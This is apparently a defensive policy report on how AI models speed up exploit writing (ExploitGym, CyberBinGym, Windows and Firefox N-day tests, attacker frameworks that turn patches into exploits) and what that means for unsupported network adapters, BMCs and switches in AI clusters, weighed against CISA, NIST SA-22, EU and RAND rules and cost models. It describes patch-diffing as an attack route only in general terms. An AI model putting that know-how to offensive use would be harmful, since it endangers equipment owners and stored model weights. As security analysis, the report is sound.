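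Taking control of a program through a flaw is much harder than triggering the flaw, which may only crash the program, and tests from 2026 measure this separately. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. The models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to gain control. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, taking 50 to 55 minutes on average. The next best model succeeded on 54. The researchers had switched off standard defences for these runs. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

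*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that is closer to an attacker's position on the day a vendor publishes a fix. Mythos Preview received the software from before and after the fix, but no input that triggered the flaw. It wrote exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before the corrected browser reached users.

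The same researchers also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview could crash the system with 18 of them and take full control with eight, at a total cost of $15,700. The slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). No other model in the Windows test produced a full exploit.

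*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even less help, providing only compiled programs without source code, descriptions or function names. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of 100 flaws and produced exploits on 20 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced six exploits, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, produced none.

Dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes gives the price of one working exploit:

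| Test | Model | Targets | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 898 flaws, source code provided | 120 (13%) | About $260 |
| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 21 Windows kernel flaws | 8 (38%) | About $2,000 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 100 compiled programs | 20 (20%) | About $140 |

The Windows exploits probably cost more because Windows had its normal defences switched on. The success rates can't be used to rank the models because the targets and the help provided were so different.

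Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so the results don't show that the median exploit lag is now a few hours. The median for the whole set is longer than the test lasted. Some of those 13 flaws may be impossible to exploit. However, each model had only a few attempts, and an attacker needs just one suitable flaw. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

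### Open models and real attacks

Companies can restrict who uses their strongest models. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's usual safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. Such filters do not restrict someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. At the time, Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of their 41 browser-engine tests, and Anthropic's other models did so in none. About five months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn published Firefox fixes into a full attack for about $1,000 of computing. They compromised six recent releases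 before the fixes had reached users.

Attackers have built similar systems. In November 2026, Google reported a framework that turned patches into exploits without human involvement, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's researchers found it on an attacker's exposed server, where it monitored popular web applications for security updates and launched attacks itself, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026).

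*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, relays a case from the security company GreyNoise. Four days after two flaws in a print-management server became public, one operator's AI agents wrote exploits for them. The agents broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting work, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations.

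These cases show that the laboratory results hold for at least some real targets. They are too recent to appear in the yearly statistics, and Kutscher does not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

### Fixes that reveal flaws in older products

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a new product, it effectively reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the software before and after the update. If an older product contains the same code but the vendor no longer supports it, attackers can use what they learn from the update against that product, and its owner gets no fix.

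Wijayadi and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to compare a vulnerable program with its repaired version. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited two flaws when it had only the old program and five when it also had the repaired one. The number of flaws it could trigger rose from 11 to 18. In 17 of the 26 successful runs across all models, the researchers could trace the exploit directly to differences between the two versions. The sample is small, but the result is easy to explain, because the repaired version shows the model where to look and lets it check that it has found the right flaw.

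The network card that did not get NVIDIA's September 2025 firmware update is in this position if it shares the repaired code with the five variants that did. AMD's MI210 had the same problem temporarily. AMD fixed a memory leak for the MI300X 13 months before it did so for the MI210, and in that time an attacker could have used the newer chip's driver to find the flaw in the older one.

The experiment doesn't quite match these cases, because its two programs were versions of the same product. An attacker who starts from a newer product must also confirm that the older one has the flaw and adapt the exploit to it. Models can probably help with this too. OpenAI reports that engineers at Trail of Bits used its models to build a reusable system for finding variants of known flaws.

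A vendor can't solve the problem by saying little about its fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw in open-source software before the fix was public, working from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. In Wijayadi's comparison, GPT-5.6 could trigger 11 of the 20 flaws even without the repaired program. Withholding a fix would also leave owners of the newer product exposed, so vendors have good reason to publish it.

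### Speed, number of flaws and obscurity

AI could help attackers by shortening exploit lag, increasing the number of flaws found each year, and making obscure firmware worth attacking. These effects have different consequences for old equipment, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The experiments provide strong evidence that AI can write some exploits in hours, and the print-server case shows an attacker using it to do so. Faster exploit development makes little difference to an unsupported product that will stay in use for years. VulnCheck's 2026 sample includes 55 flaws that were more than four years old when the first evidence of attacks appeared, and an unsupported product would still have any of these that its vendor hadn't fixed before support ended.

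Google counted 5,045 published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). High-risk flaws rose from 131 to 350. AI's share of the increase is uncertain, because Garrity found only 1,061 flaws attributed to AI in the two collections examined. But AI's contribution could become large. In an October test, OpenAI's agents confirmed 1,724 flaws in Linux within 30 hours and wrote 948 exploits, at about $1,280 each, that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

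Faster discovery of flaws is worse for unsupported equipment than shorter exploit lag, because the flaws accumulate. If researchers find two flaws a year in a switch its vendor no longer supports, it has six unpatched flaws after three years, or 12 if they find four a year. On a supported switch, each update fixes most of them.

So far, few of the extra flaws have led to known attacks. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest. However, his figures end in June 2026, before the release of GLM 5.3 and the attacks described above, and attackers often don't exploit a flaw until a year or more after it is published.

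The argument about obscure firmware is mostly economic. Suppose an exploit for an uncommon switch would earn a criminal group $20,000. The group won't pay an expert $50,000 to write it, but it might pay $2,000 for the computing an AI would need to write it. A state that wants a leading developer's weights would probably have paid either price, so cheaper exploits should increase the number of groups able to attack such equipment more than they change what the best attackers can do. But even a state has a limited number of experts, and AI would let it examine more of a target's equipment at once.

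There is little direct evidence that attackers have moved towards obscure equipment. A third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 were in website management systems, and the AI-driven attacks above targeted popular software. Spies do target routers and other core network devices, as Kutscher reports, but they did so before these AI models existed. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 published exploits for flaws from 2025, but this count isn't clear evidence of a shift either, because much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

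### From tested software to closed firmware

None of these experiments used the firmware of a network adapter, a switch or a BMC. How well the results transfer depends on the part:

| Part of a cluster | Closest target in the tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DGX OS and Linux-based switch systems | Linux kernel | The vendor's own additions |
| GPU driver | Windows and Linux kernels | Testing needs a real GPU |
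| BMC | Compiled network programs | The firmware is built for a particular server board |
| Adapter and switch firmware | None | Specialised chips and few public tools |

Models exploited both Windows and the compiled programs without source code, so its absence no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. In the Windows test, the models had some help that firmware makers may not provide, including Microsoft's public list of function names. The compiled programs came from open-source projects, so a model might have recognised some of the code from its training, although the researchers saw no sign that it had memorised particular flaws.

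Hardware access is probably a bigger obstacle. In all of these tests, the model could run the target repeatedly, crash it and start again from a clean copy. That is easy with a virtual machine and much harder with an adapter that stops responding after a failed attempt. Setting up the target was a problem even for ordinary software in 2025. CVE-Genie failed to do it for 110 of its 841 flaws, and the agents in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) consistently failed when a target needed several components working together.

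A well-funded attacker can buy an old adapter or server second-hand, so the need for hardware is likely to add time and cost without preventing the attack. Once somebody has built a test rig, the model can use it for every later flaw in the same product.

Weak test tools make each attempt less informative. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason the Linux kernel was harder to exploit than ordinary programs, since a crashed kernel leaves little information about what went wrong. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs and only 6% of those in the kernel. Firmware may be harder still, since many devices give outsiders no way to watch the software run. But this difficulty may not last. Five months after those results came out, OpenAI's newer model was writing hundreds of Linux kernel exploits, though it could choose which flaws to exploit.

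Old firmware may also be easier to attack because it has fewer protections. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and added standard protections, the model succeeded on only two. Firmware from 2018 may lack several of these protections, in which case the results from the unprotected programs would be the better comparison.

Xiao and colleagues expect devices with "vendor-locked firmware" to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. I think this is likely for BMCs, which run fairly ordinary software such as web servers. For adapters and switches it is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it publicly.

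### Defenders with the same models

Vendors and owners can use AI to find flaws before attackers do and fix them. OpenAI's Linux system also wrote patches, which people reviewed before reporting the flaws to the maintainers. In *PatchBench* (2026), 11 AI agents each attempted 213 repair tasks for about $6,500 in total, or less than $3 per attempt. Garrity thinks giving defenders better models will probably help them more than it helps attackers.

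This may well be right for supported products, but writing the patch is only part of the work. *PatchBench* found that checking a repair only against the original attack inflates the scores, so some patches block that attack but leave the flaw in place. People also have to review, release and install the patch. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a drive to repair the company's own systems that involved more than 250 people, even though the company had access to the latest models. Anthropic's programme for finding flaws had produced 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them.

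Most of this help is unavailable if the vendor will not issue a fix. The owner of an adapter that the vendor no longer supports could use a model to find a flaw in it, but reporting the flaw would not lead to a fix. The owner usually lacks the source code needed to build new firmware safely, and many devices reject firmware without the maker's digital signature. A mistake in replacing the firmware could also disable the card. An attacker needs only one working exploit for the same adapter, which requires no signature or permission from the vendor.

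Owners of open systems such as SONiC can use AI to repair the software themselves. Cheaper repairs could also let vendors support old products for longer, but vendors would still have to keep the old hardware and test each release on it. Owners who can neither repair the software nor get vendor support can use AI to identify which old devices share a newly published flaw, then turn off the affected function or isolate those devices. The time for this is shrinking, so it helps to have an accurate inventory before a flaw is published.

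## Rules and cost models for replacing equipment

Under existing rules, most AI developers can decide when to replace unsupported equipment. The firmest deadlines apply to US civilian agencies, while the duties in the European Union's new product security law fall on manufacturers.

### The US directive on edge devices

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US civilian agencies to clear unsupported "edge devices", such as firewalls, off their networks. The periods listed in Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* give this timetable:

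| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update supported devices that run unsupported software, if a supported version exists |
| May 2026 | List their unsupported devices |
| February 2027 | Remove devices that have already lost support |
| August 2027 | Replace all the unsupported devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such devices |

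ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026) also gives agencies 12 to 18 months to replace the devices. CISA has a preliminary list of devices that have lost support or soon will, but has not published it, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Private owners therefore can't check their own switches against it.

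The directive also covers agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and for services that others host for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. A company that hosts a model for an agency might therefore have to replace an old firewall protecting that model. The directive does not otherwise bind private AI developers.

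Even in a federal agency's own cluster, CISA's order would cover only some of the equipment. The definition in Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* includes switches, firewalls, routers and load balancers, but the concern is with devices on the network boundary. An InfiniBand switch deep inside a cluster would probably fall outside the definition, as would a baseboard management controller (BMC), which is not a networking device. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes CISA's explanation that attackers like edge devices because they reach into the network and connect to identity systems. A BMC on a badly separated management network has a similar reach.

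A year is a long time to keep a device that has lost support. When CISA knew that attackers were exploiting flaws in old Cisco firewalls, it gave agencies five days to disconnect the ones whose support was ending.

### Control SA-22

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US agencies must apply to their systems. When a developer, vendor or manufacturer stops supporting a component, control SA-22, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SA-22*, calls for the owner to either replace it or arrange support in-house or from an outside provider. NIST includes SA-22 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it applies even where a failure would do little harm.

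The control covers more of a cluster than the edge-device directive does, since an adapter, a BMC or a processor would count as a "component." According to West Texas A&M's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, NIST's notes on the control treat firmware updates, spare parts and maintenance contracts as support. Their example of an unsupported component is one that no longer gets critical patches. On that reading, a Cisco switch in the last two years of its hardware support is already unsupported, even though Cisco would still replace a broken fan.

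SA-22 sets no deadline for replacement, and an owner can easily satisfy its second option on paper by declaring that it supports an old adapter in-house. That declaration means little if the adapter accepts only firmware signed by its maker. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's policy, *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, repeats NIST's advice that isolating an unsupported component can reduce its risk. When universities adopt SA-22 as policy in this way, it also covers their research clusters.

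Some commercial clusters come under SA-22 through FedRAMP, which, according to Cloudaware's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, includes the control at all three impact levels. The control applies only within the "authorisation boundary", the part of a cloud service that FedRAMP has approved. A developer could run a model for agencies on machines inside the boundary and train the next model on machines outside it. SA-22 would then not cover the machines that hold the more valuable weights.

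FedRAMP also passes CISA's emergency orders on to cloud companies. An October 2025 order covered any device from F5, a network equipment maker, that was past the end of support. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) "requested" that providers look for affected devices within their boundaries. By February 2026, FedRAMP (2026) told providers they "must" identify affected Cisco systems and report back by a fixed hour. Both orders apply only to systems within a provider's boundary.

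### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Most of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies from 11 December 2027. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including nearly every part of an AI cluster. Manufacturers must handle security flaws effectively for a "support period" of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The preamble lists motherboards, processors and switches among products that people often use for more than five years, and the EU expects their makers to support them for longer.

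It is unclear how much longer the support period must be. European Commission staff write in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) that a manufacturer need not simply match the period to the product's expected time in use, and can also weigh other factors, such as the support its competitors offer. A maker of servers that typically run for six years could probably defend a six-year period and might try to defend five. If makers choose periods that are too short, the Commission can set a higher minimum for that type of product.

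The support period starts separately for each unit. In the Commission's example, a manufacturer puts 10,000 devices on the market in January 2028 with support until January 2033. If it makes 5,000 more of the same model in January 2030, it has to set a new support period for those, normally lasting until at least January 2035. This would be a large change for server buyers, because the last H200 servers that Cisco shipped in September 2026 get two years and nine months of fixes, while an identical server first put on the EU market in 2028 would need at least five years.

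A unit loses support time while it is in a distributor's warehouse, and the distributor may sell it even after support has ended. But the manufacturer must state at the time of purchase the month and year when support ends. That alone would answer the question customers have repeatedly asked on Dell's and NVIDIA's forums.

Manufacturers must also provide security updates free of charge and keep each one available for at least ten years. NVIDIA lists access to new DGX firmware as a benefit of a paid support contract, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, at least for security fixes. The EU allows a manufacturer and a business customer to agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Second owners could gain the most because they often cannot get a support contract.

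The server maker would also become responsible for other companies' parts. If a component has a flaw and its support has ended, European Commission staff expect the maker of the whole product to replace the component or write a patch itself, unless another measure reduces the risk enough. NVIDIA's current DGX terms include no such commitment.

The Act does not help most owners today. It exempts products put on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so it does not cover the large Hopper fleets. It also exempts chips that a company makes for its own use, which probably includes the TPUs that Google makes only for its own data centres. Owners of clusters outside the EU have no rights under the Act, though makers may find it simpler to offer everyone the same firmware.

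The Act could shorten support for some older models. A maker that does not want to promise five more years of support for an old switch can stop selling it in the EU before the deadline. If the maker ends sales everywhere, the final support period would start sooner under the vendors' usual rules.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks using a flaw in its product must alert the authorities within 24 hours and inform affected users. This duty covers products sold before the Act, but the manufacturer doesn't have to fix the flaw in those products. The owner of an old adapter could therefore learn that attackers are using a flaw in it and still have no patch to install.

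### Advice on protecting model weights

RAND's advice on protecting model weights is voluntary, and RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND's summary tables for these levels have no entry for unsupported equipment. They list software updates that are "moderately frequent" at SL1 and "very frequent" at SL3, which an owner cannot provide once the vendor stops issuing them. At SL2, RAND calls for every network device to be visible and trackable, and an owner needs that record to look up support dates. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard, and therefore with SA-22. A developer that followed RAND's advice up to SL4 would have to replace unsupported components or find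 another source of support, even if it had no government customers.

At SL5, RAND wants developers to make their own hardware or buy it from an extremely reliable source. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres built specifically to run models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. This design should make a flaw in one old switch less useful to an attacker. The proposal is little help to the owner of an ordinary cluster deciding what to do with its adapters next year.

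### A simple exposure model

With *P* for patch lag and *X* for exploit lag, both in days, a machine's exposure to one flaw is:

exposure = *P* − *X*, or zero if *X* is longer

For an unsupported part, the number of days until the owner removes it, *R*, takes the place of *P*.

The next table shows what happens if exploit lag falls from 180 days to five. A five-day lag is not extreme, since AI models have written some exploits within hours.

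| Part | Exposure if *X* is 180 days | Exposure if *X* is 5 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, patched after 30 days | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Supported, patched after 180 days | 0 | 175 | 175 |
| Unsupported, one year from removal | 185 | 360 | 175 |

Faster exploits add as many days of exposure for the slowly patched part as for the unsupported one. They create a serious problem for the owner of the slowly patched part, who had none before, but patching sooner solves most of it without buying anything. Patching after 30 days instead of 180 reduces exposure by 150 days per flaw when exploits take five days to appear, but makes no difference when they take 180.

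How much faster exploits strengthen the case for replacement depends on how quickly the owner patches the new part. If the owner takes 180 days, replacing the unsupported part avoids 185 days of exposure at both the old exploit speed (185 − 0) and the new one (360 − 175). As long as *R* and *P* are both at least as long as *X*, the benefit of replacement is (*R* − *X*) − (*P* − *X*) = *R* − *P*, so the attacker's speed cancels out. With a 30-day patch lag, the benefit rises from 185 days at the old speed to 335 at the new one. An owner that patches slowly should therefore fix its maintenance before buying new hardware in response to faster exploits.

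Long patch lags occur in practice. RAND notes that the breach of the password company LastPass began with a software flaw that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. Even an attacker who needed 180 days to write the exploit would have had about a year and a half to use it.

The one-year case in the table also matches the time CISA's directive gives agencies to deal with devices that have already lost support. If a new flaw became public on the first day and an exploit appeared five days later, an agency that used the full year would be exposed for 360 days.

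### The number of flaws

The exposure formula applies to a single flaw and assumes an attacker wants to use it. Attackers are known to have used about 1.3% of published flaws. If that rate applies to an unsupported part and the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers use at least one of *n* flaws is 1 − 0.987ⁿ.

| Years in use after support ends | Chance with two new flaws a year | Chance with four new flaws a year |
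|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 14.5% |

Two serious flaws a year is plausible for software that people examine closely. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Firmware for an uncommon adapter may have fewer published flaws, partly because fewer people have looked for them, though AI could help find more.

Doubling the number of flaws nearly doubles the chance in every row. An owner that wants to keep its risk constant must remove the part in about half the time, because one year with four flaws carries the same risk as two years with two.

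Faster exploits matter much less over these periods. If six flaws appear at even intervals over three years and each exploit is ready 180 days after its flaw appears, attackers can use all but the last flaw, because the owner replaces the part before that exploit is ready. Cutting the delay to five days therefore adds one usable flaw, while doubling the rate of discovery adds six.

### Adding costs

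Whether earlier replacement is worth the money depends on what the cluster holds. A hypothetical cluster has 100 servers with 800 network adapters, and the adapters lose support three years before the owner plans to retire the servers. New adapters would cost $1 million, including installation. New servers would cost a net $10 million after subtracting the resale value of the old ones and the value of the extra work the new ones do. This example assumes that one in 100 attacks on the adapters ends with the theft of the model weights.

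With two flaws a year, the chance of theft over the three years is 7.6% of 1%, or about one in 1,300. Replacement pays if the weights are worth more than these amounts:

| Choice | Two flaws a year | Four flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the adapters | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Replace the servers | $13 billion | $7 billion |

On these figures, a leading developer should replace the adapters, while a university running open-weight models has no reason to. Replacing whole servers because of one old part is hard to justify for anyone except the owners of the most valuable weights.

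The results depend heavily on the guesses. If only one attack in 1,000 led to theft, every amount in the table would be ten times higher. The 1.3% rate is an average across all kinds of software and counts only known attacks, so it could be far too low for attacks by a state that has chosen its target. It could also be too high for an adapter that an outsider can barely reach.

An owner's cost calculations will also tend to favour keeping old equipment, because they leave out most of the harm that a stolen model could do to others. RAND argues that the theft of a sufficiently capable model could threaten national security. The best argument for a rule that binds developers is that owners would bear little of this harm themselves, and it is strongest for the few clusters that hold the most dangerous models.

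Faster patching looks cheaper than buying new adapters. The July 2026 firmware update for the DGX B200 takes about 80 minutes per server, so 12 updates a year would take 16 hours, or 0.2% of the year. For 100 servers with eight GPUs each, rented at $4 per GPU-hour, the lost rent is about $51,000 a year. Testing and staff time may cost more than that, and stopping a large training run is awkward. Still, an owner could pay for several years of monthly updates for less than the price of new adapters.

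### Retiring machines when support ends

The simplest policy is to retire each machine as soon as any important part loses support. This policy is easy to write down, and an auditor can check it if the owner knows when support ends for each of those parts.

Retiring equipment when fixes end would be very expensive for some equipment. A $300,000 server costs $50,000 a year if its owner keeps it for six years, but about $109,000 a year if the owner retires it after two years and nine months, when fixes end for the last of Cisco's H200 servers.

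Chip scarcity is a more serious objection. The roughly 5.1 million NVIDIA chips that will be at least four years old at the end of 2028 amount to more than a year of the company's sales at the 2025 rate, and CoreWeave's older GPUs were already largely sold out in 2026. A developer that retires working accelerators may therefore be unable to replace their computing power, and its managers will be under pressure to grant exceptions. If everybody expects the policy to be broken, a slower one that the developer will follow is better.

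New machines have flaws too, as Intel's M70KLP server and Cisco's newer firewalls did. The advantage of a new server is that someone is still responsible for fixing its flaws. This is worth a lot when flaws keep appearing, but only if the owner installs the fixes.

If the owner sells its old servers, the problem passes to the buyer, though probably with less valuable weights at stake.

### Replacing only the part that lost support

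In the hypothetical cluster, new adapters cost a tenth as much as new servers, remove the same weakness, and keep the scarce accelerators in service. For adapters, disks and switches, replacing the part is usually better than replacing the whole server.

This doesn't work for every part. An owner can't upgrade an Ice Lake processor without changing the board, and a new copy of the removable BMC card in Cisco's GPU servers would have the same support dates as the old one.

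EU law makes a similar distinction. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance, a spare part identical to the original falls outside the Act, but one that differs is a product in its own right, with its own support period. An owner that replaces a ConnectX-4 card with an identical one in 2028 would get no new right to fixes, while a newer model would usually come with at least five years of support.

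Partial replacement also creates more combinations to test. A newer adapter may need a newer driver, which may not support the rest of the machine. NVIDIA lists firmware for both ConnectX-6 and ConnectX-7 in the DGX A100, so owners of that server have some evidence that the newer card will work. Owners of less common servers may have to test the card themselves.

### Buying early in a product's life

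Most vendors count support from a product's launch or from the end of its sale, so early buyers get more of it. A buyer who waits two years after the launch of an Intel processor loses about a third of the update period. Buying soon after launch costs nothing extra if the owner was going to buy new equipment anyway.

However, early buyers get the least tested firmware and buy when supply is shortest. They also usually have no published end-of-support date. Waiting a few months for the first round of firmware fixes seems a reasonable compromise, since it uses up only a small part of a six-year support period.

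For switches that get only three years of software fixes after end of sale, the more useful rule may be to avoid buying close to that date. Purchase timing should matter less for equipment sold in the EU from December 2027, because the Cyber Resilience Act will give each new unit its own support period.

### Paying for longer support

A contract for fixes after regular support ends lets the owner keep both the part and the accelerator. Intel and AMD both allow for such contracts, and SA-22 accepts support from an outside provider as an alternative to replacement.

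A support contract that covers only spare parts and telephone help doesn't provide fixes for new flaws, and an independent maintenance company usually can't issue firmware for a device that accepts only firmware signed by its maker. A useful contract would name each part number, give a final date for security fixes, set a maximum number of days for repairing a serious flaw, and let a later owner take over the rights. The best time to ask for these terms is before placing a large order, because the vendor could still lose the sale.

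In the hypothetical cluster, with model weights worth $1 billion and two flaws a year, three more years of timely fixes would be worth about $760,000. New adapters would cost more than that, so the owner should keep the old ones and accept a support contract at $300,000. If the vendor promised only "reasonable effort", the contract would be worth much less, because fixes could arrive after a flaw had been exploited.

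Small owners rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms. They may be worse off when large customers get them, because an attacker who obtains a copy of a private fix can use it to find the flaw. A vendor could avoid this by releasing to everyone any fix it has written for paying customers, as the EU will require during the support period.

### Moving old machines off valuable weights

An owner can keep old machines running but use them only for work that involves nothing a thief would want, such as serving open-weight models. This costs little and needs no new chips. It also fits RAND's advice for SL2 to keep copies of model weights on a limited number of monitored systems.

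An attacker can still enter a network through an old machine that holds no secrets and then move to one that does. The European Union gives this kind of attack as a reason for regulating less critical products. If the old servers' BMCs share a management network with the new ones, moving the model weights off the old servers does not remove the risk. The owner also has to separate the networks, which can serve as a stopgap while it waits for replacement parts.

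The owner also has to find suitable work for the old machines. A developer that is short of computing power will want to run its own best models on everything it has, and a rule that keeps some servers off that work will seem wasteful when demand is high. A cloud company with many kinds of customers can find work for old machines more easily.

### Maintaining open firmware

The last option is for owners to fix the software themselves. They can do this with SONiC on some switches, and OpenBMC is a similar open-source project for management controllers. Support then lasts as long as someone is willing to do the work, and AI models should make writing the patches cheaper.

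A team to maintain the firmware is a large fixed cost. Five engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $6 million over three years, six times the price of new adapters for 100 servers. Maintaining the firmware would be cheaper than replacing the adapters only above about 600 servers of the same kind. Several owners could share a team if they had the same hardware.

RAND warns that organisations with modest security budgets are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones if they build their own security products. The same probably applies to inexperienced teams writing their own firmware. At the highest security level, however, RAND favours software that the developer writes itself, so the policy suits a few very capable companies better than it suits the average owner.

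For most adapters and many server boards, the owner cannot start repairing the firmware without the vendor's help. The European Union encourages manufacturers to consider releasing source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that promises to continue the repairs. This suggestion is in the legislation's preamble, so a manufacturer can ignore it. It also covers only the source code. A device that checks for its maker's signature would still reject the repaired firmware unless the maker signed it or provided a way to turn off the check, which an attacker might also use.
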